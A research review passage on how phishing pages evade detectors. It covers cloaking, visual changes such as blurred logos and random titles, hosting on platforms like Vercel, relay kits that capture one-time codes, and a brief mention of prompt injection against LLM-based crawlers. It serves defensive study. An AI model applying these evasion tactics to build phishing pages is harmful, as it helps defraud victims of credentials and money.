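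Crawlers can adapt too. PhishParrot, for example, uses a language model to decide how to approach each suspicious site, which is probably more useful than having the model judge the "404" page that a cloaked site would otherwise return.

### Pages that a commercial detector found difficult

Cloaking avoids the classifier altogether. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked at whether phishers also try to fool classifiers. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients, which many laboratory attacks use.

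The researchers then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses neural networks to compare pages with well-known brands' sites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so people had to check them. The great majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A page can differ from the training data simply because its design is new, so this is weak evidence of deliberate evasion.

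The researchers looked more closely at 100 of the remaining pages. Two researchers examined each page and tried to infer what had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts.

| Apparent cause | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
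| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages had more than one of these features. None of the changes requires knowledge of machine learning. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues note that such tactics have been known for decades and attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted.

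A phisher can adapt to a detector without using gradients. The same researchers studied a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to fool a detector whose workings they could not see. The winning team needed only 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their own expertise instead of an automated attack. The winners were also the last to submit, so they may have done a lot of work despite making few attempts. The lack of evidence for gradient attacks therefore doesn't rule out trial and error by hand, which would produce the kinds of change in the table.

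#### What people made of these pages

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained hundreds of phishing pages that a similar commercial detector had marked as uncertain in late 2022. Most were so poorly made that a visitor would probably have become suspicious. The researchers showed 126 people a selection of crude and convincing pages without mentioning phishing. Most people recognised some of the pages as fake, but other pages deceived almost everyone.

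Yuan and colleagues used 28 of the 100 pages from July 2022 in a larger experiment. One group of 235 people judged ordinary phishing pages, and another group of the same size judged pages that had got past a detector. People recognised the 28 real evasive pages as phishing more often than they did the ordinary phishing pages. The 28 pages imitated eight brands, while the ordinary ones imitated 15, which may explain part of the difference.

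If phishers altered these pages on purpose, they lost victims by doing so. Carelessness is a simpler explanation, since a blurred logo and a clumsy layout can confuse a detector and also put visitors off. Skilled evasion doesn't have to put people off. Yuan and colleagues also altered phishing pages themselves, and pages with three of the four kinds of change, including a new background image, deceived people about as often as ordinary phishing pages did. Only added typos made people clearly more suspicious.

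### How old clues lost their value

Phishers have also changed where and how they host their pages, which has weakened several features that early classifiers relied on.

The lack of an encrypted connection was a useful sign of fraud in 2010, but by 2018 Oest, Safei and colleagues reported that phishers commonly used encryption certificates, including free ones. In *Catching Phishers By Their Bait* (2021), Bijmans, Booij and colleagues used certificates to find phishing sites. They collected 70 Dutch phishing kits and, from September 2020 to January 2021, searched for new certificates that might belong to sites imitating Dutch financial companies. Their work shows that a certificate was no longer much reassurance, but the method finds only encrypted sites, so it can't measure what share of phishing sites use encryption.

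Domain age has a similar problem. Oest, Safei and colleagues also examined 172,620 phishing addresses that the Anti-Phishing Working Group received in the first half of 2017. Only 29% appeared within a month of the domain's registration, and 53% were on domains more than a year old. The researchers think many of the older domains belonged to legitimate sites that phishers had hacked, though they did not verify this. Some were free domains that phishers could renew or take over.

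Allagan and colleagues rated domain age as very hard to fake, which is right for a phisher who registers a new domain and waits for it to age. But a phisher who hacks a ten-year-old site gets its age, and probably its visitor traffic and incoming links, on the first day.

A phisher can get much the same benefit without hacking anything, by using a legitimate platform where anyone can publish a page. The domain's age, certificate and reputation then describe the platform rather than the person who made the page. In August 2025, many of the most common domains in Dalton and colleagues' phishing addresses belonged to such platforms, including Vercel and Blogspot. *TraceScope* (2026) describes a scam on Google Forms that promised a "benefit program" and asked for names, addresses and US Social Security numbers.

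Hosting on a platform also makes blocking harder, because a blocklist can't include the whole domain without blocking every legitimate page on it. Of the kits that Ousat and colleagues studied, 140 copied themselves to a new random address on the same site and sent visitors there. This can help on a domain that blocklist maintainers don't want to block, but it does little for a phisher whose entire domain is already on a blocklist.

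A brand-comparison detector still works on a page hosted on Vercel if the page shows a bank's logo, but it has more trouble with pages that show no logo. In TraceScope's evaluation, existing detectors, including Phishpedia, caught only about 0% to 12% of pages without logos, while TraceScope caught 56%. One such page, aimed at Korean speakers, had only email and password fields and a warning that the account was restricted.

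### Relay kits, AI-built pages and injected text

Some newer phishing kits immediately pass whatever the victim types to the real site and return its response, so the phisher can use a one-time code before it expires. The security industry calls this an adversary-in-the-middle attack.

Few counts of these kits exist, but there is good evidence that phishers collect one-time codes. Ousat and colleagues monitored the Telegram accounts to which some kits sent stolen data. In 101 days they captured 8,635 messages, including 425 text-message codes, 509 username and password pairs, and 370 credit cards. The codes expire within minutes, so a person or program was presumably ready to use them. The messages don't show how many of the kits relayed logins automatically.

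Relaying could also defeat DynaPhish's test with made-up credentials, because the real site would reject them and the kit would pass the rejection on.

Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes one relay kit, NakedPages, that gives its page a different random title each time. Other kits vary logos, colours, backgrounds and layouts. The company infers that phishers do this to defeat automated comparisons with real login pages, but it gives no counts and sells protection against such attacks. Still, it is hard to think of another reason for the random titles, since they take extra work and victims gain nothing from them.

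This variation fits a remark by Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, that Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues quote. In Berlin's view, calculating an attack on a classifier takes little effort compared with building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable mark in common.

AI tools that build websites could make it easier to produce varied phishing pages. If each fake page had its own code, detectors that look for reused templates, such as AZProtect, could become less effective. But counts of phishing pages by hosting platform don't measure how many were built with AI tools, because a page on Vercel may come from an AI tool, a phishing kit or a person.

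Koide and colleagues found no clear case of prompt injection on live sites. This suggests that the tactic was not yet widespread among the sites they could reach, but they could easily have missed a few cases, especially on cloaked sites.

### Deliberate evasion or convenience

A change that helps a phishing page escape detection may have a different purpose. Free hosting saves a phisher the cost of a domain, and a certificate prevents browser warnings about an unencrypted page. A phisher may leave out a logo because a login page with no brand works on customers of every email provider. The largest category in Ousat and colleagues' collection was "generic/spear phishing", with 255 of the 1,300 kits, which suggests that many phishers don't need a particular company's logo.

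Some changes to phishing kits may help them avoid detection without being intended to. Ousat and colleagues compared the structure of the kits' server code and found groups of closely related kits. The largest group contained 17 kits that imitated banks such as Wells Fargo and Bank of America. Some had different messages for victims, and others had added or removed pages. Such differences can mislead a detector that looks for near-copies of known phishing pages, but the researchers point out that phishers may have made them just to keep up with changes to the banks' sites.

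The way researchers find pages makes the problem worse. A collection of pages that confused a detector will contain many features that confuse detectors, whatever the phishers intended. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 phishing pages have a blurred logo, in every case because the phisher copied a poor image. If the detector is uncertain about 20% of the blurred pages and 2% of the others, the result is as follows:

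| | All phishing pages | Pages the detector is uncertain about |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred logo | 300 | 60 |
| No blurred logo | 9,700 | 194 |
| Share with a blurred logo | 3% | 24% |

The 24% in this example is almost the same as the 23 blurred logos in the 100 real pages, although nobody in the example blurred a logo to escape detection. Even to learn whether blurring makes detection harder, researchers would need to know how common it is among pages that the detector caught easily. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* also points out that only the phisher could confirm the real motive.

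The collections also leave out the most successful evasions. The detector that Draganovic and colleagues studied blocks pages that closely match a brand, passes pages that match none, and sends those in between to human analysts. All of their pages came from the group sent to analysts, so the study missed any phishing page altered enough to match no brand and pass as legitimate. Collections of kits have a similar gap, because researchers obtain kits only from sites that someone has already found.

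The first bias makes accidental changes look like evasion, while the second hides skilled evasion. The evidence of deliberate evasion is strongest for server filters that list security companies by name, because those filters have no other plausible use. It is much weaker for changes to a page's appearance.

### What would show adaptation to a particular classifier

A filter that blocks Google's crawler shows that a phisher wants to avoid Google, but not that the phisher knows or cares how Google's classifier works. Stronger evidence would have to link a change the phisher makes to one specific detector rather than to detection in general.

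One sign of deliberate evasion would be a cluster of scores just below a detector's threshold. If phishers adjusted their logos until Phishpedia passed them, for example, many logos would score just under its 0.83 threshold and few just over it. Logos that were only poor copies should have a smooth spread of scores instead. If the developers then lowered the threshold to 0.80, the cluster would move below 0.80 only if the changes to the logos were deliberate.

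A company could also test whether phishers are adapting to its detector by keeping a second, equally accurate one that it never deploys. Suppose both miss 10% of phishing pages at first, and a year later the deployed one misses 30% and the unused one 12%. Ordinary changes in the web could explain a similar loss for both, but not easily such a large gap. The two detectors would need to rely on different features, because otherwise a page altered to fool one would often fool the other. The company would also need to repeat the comparison with several pairs, in case one detector loses accuracy faster for reasons unrelated to phishers.

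The most direct evidence would come from the phishers' own tools and behaviour. A phishing kit might contain a copy of Chrome's classifier, or code that submits each new page to a detector and keeps only those that pass. A detector's records might include dozens of slightly different versions of a page that someone submitted shortly before a campaign began. Developers would have such records only for detectors that outsiders query remotely, not for classifiers that run on the phisher's own computer, as Chrome's does.
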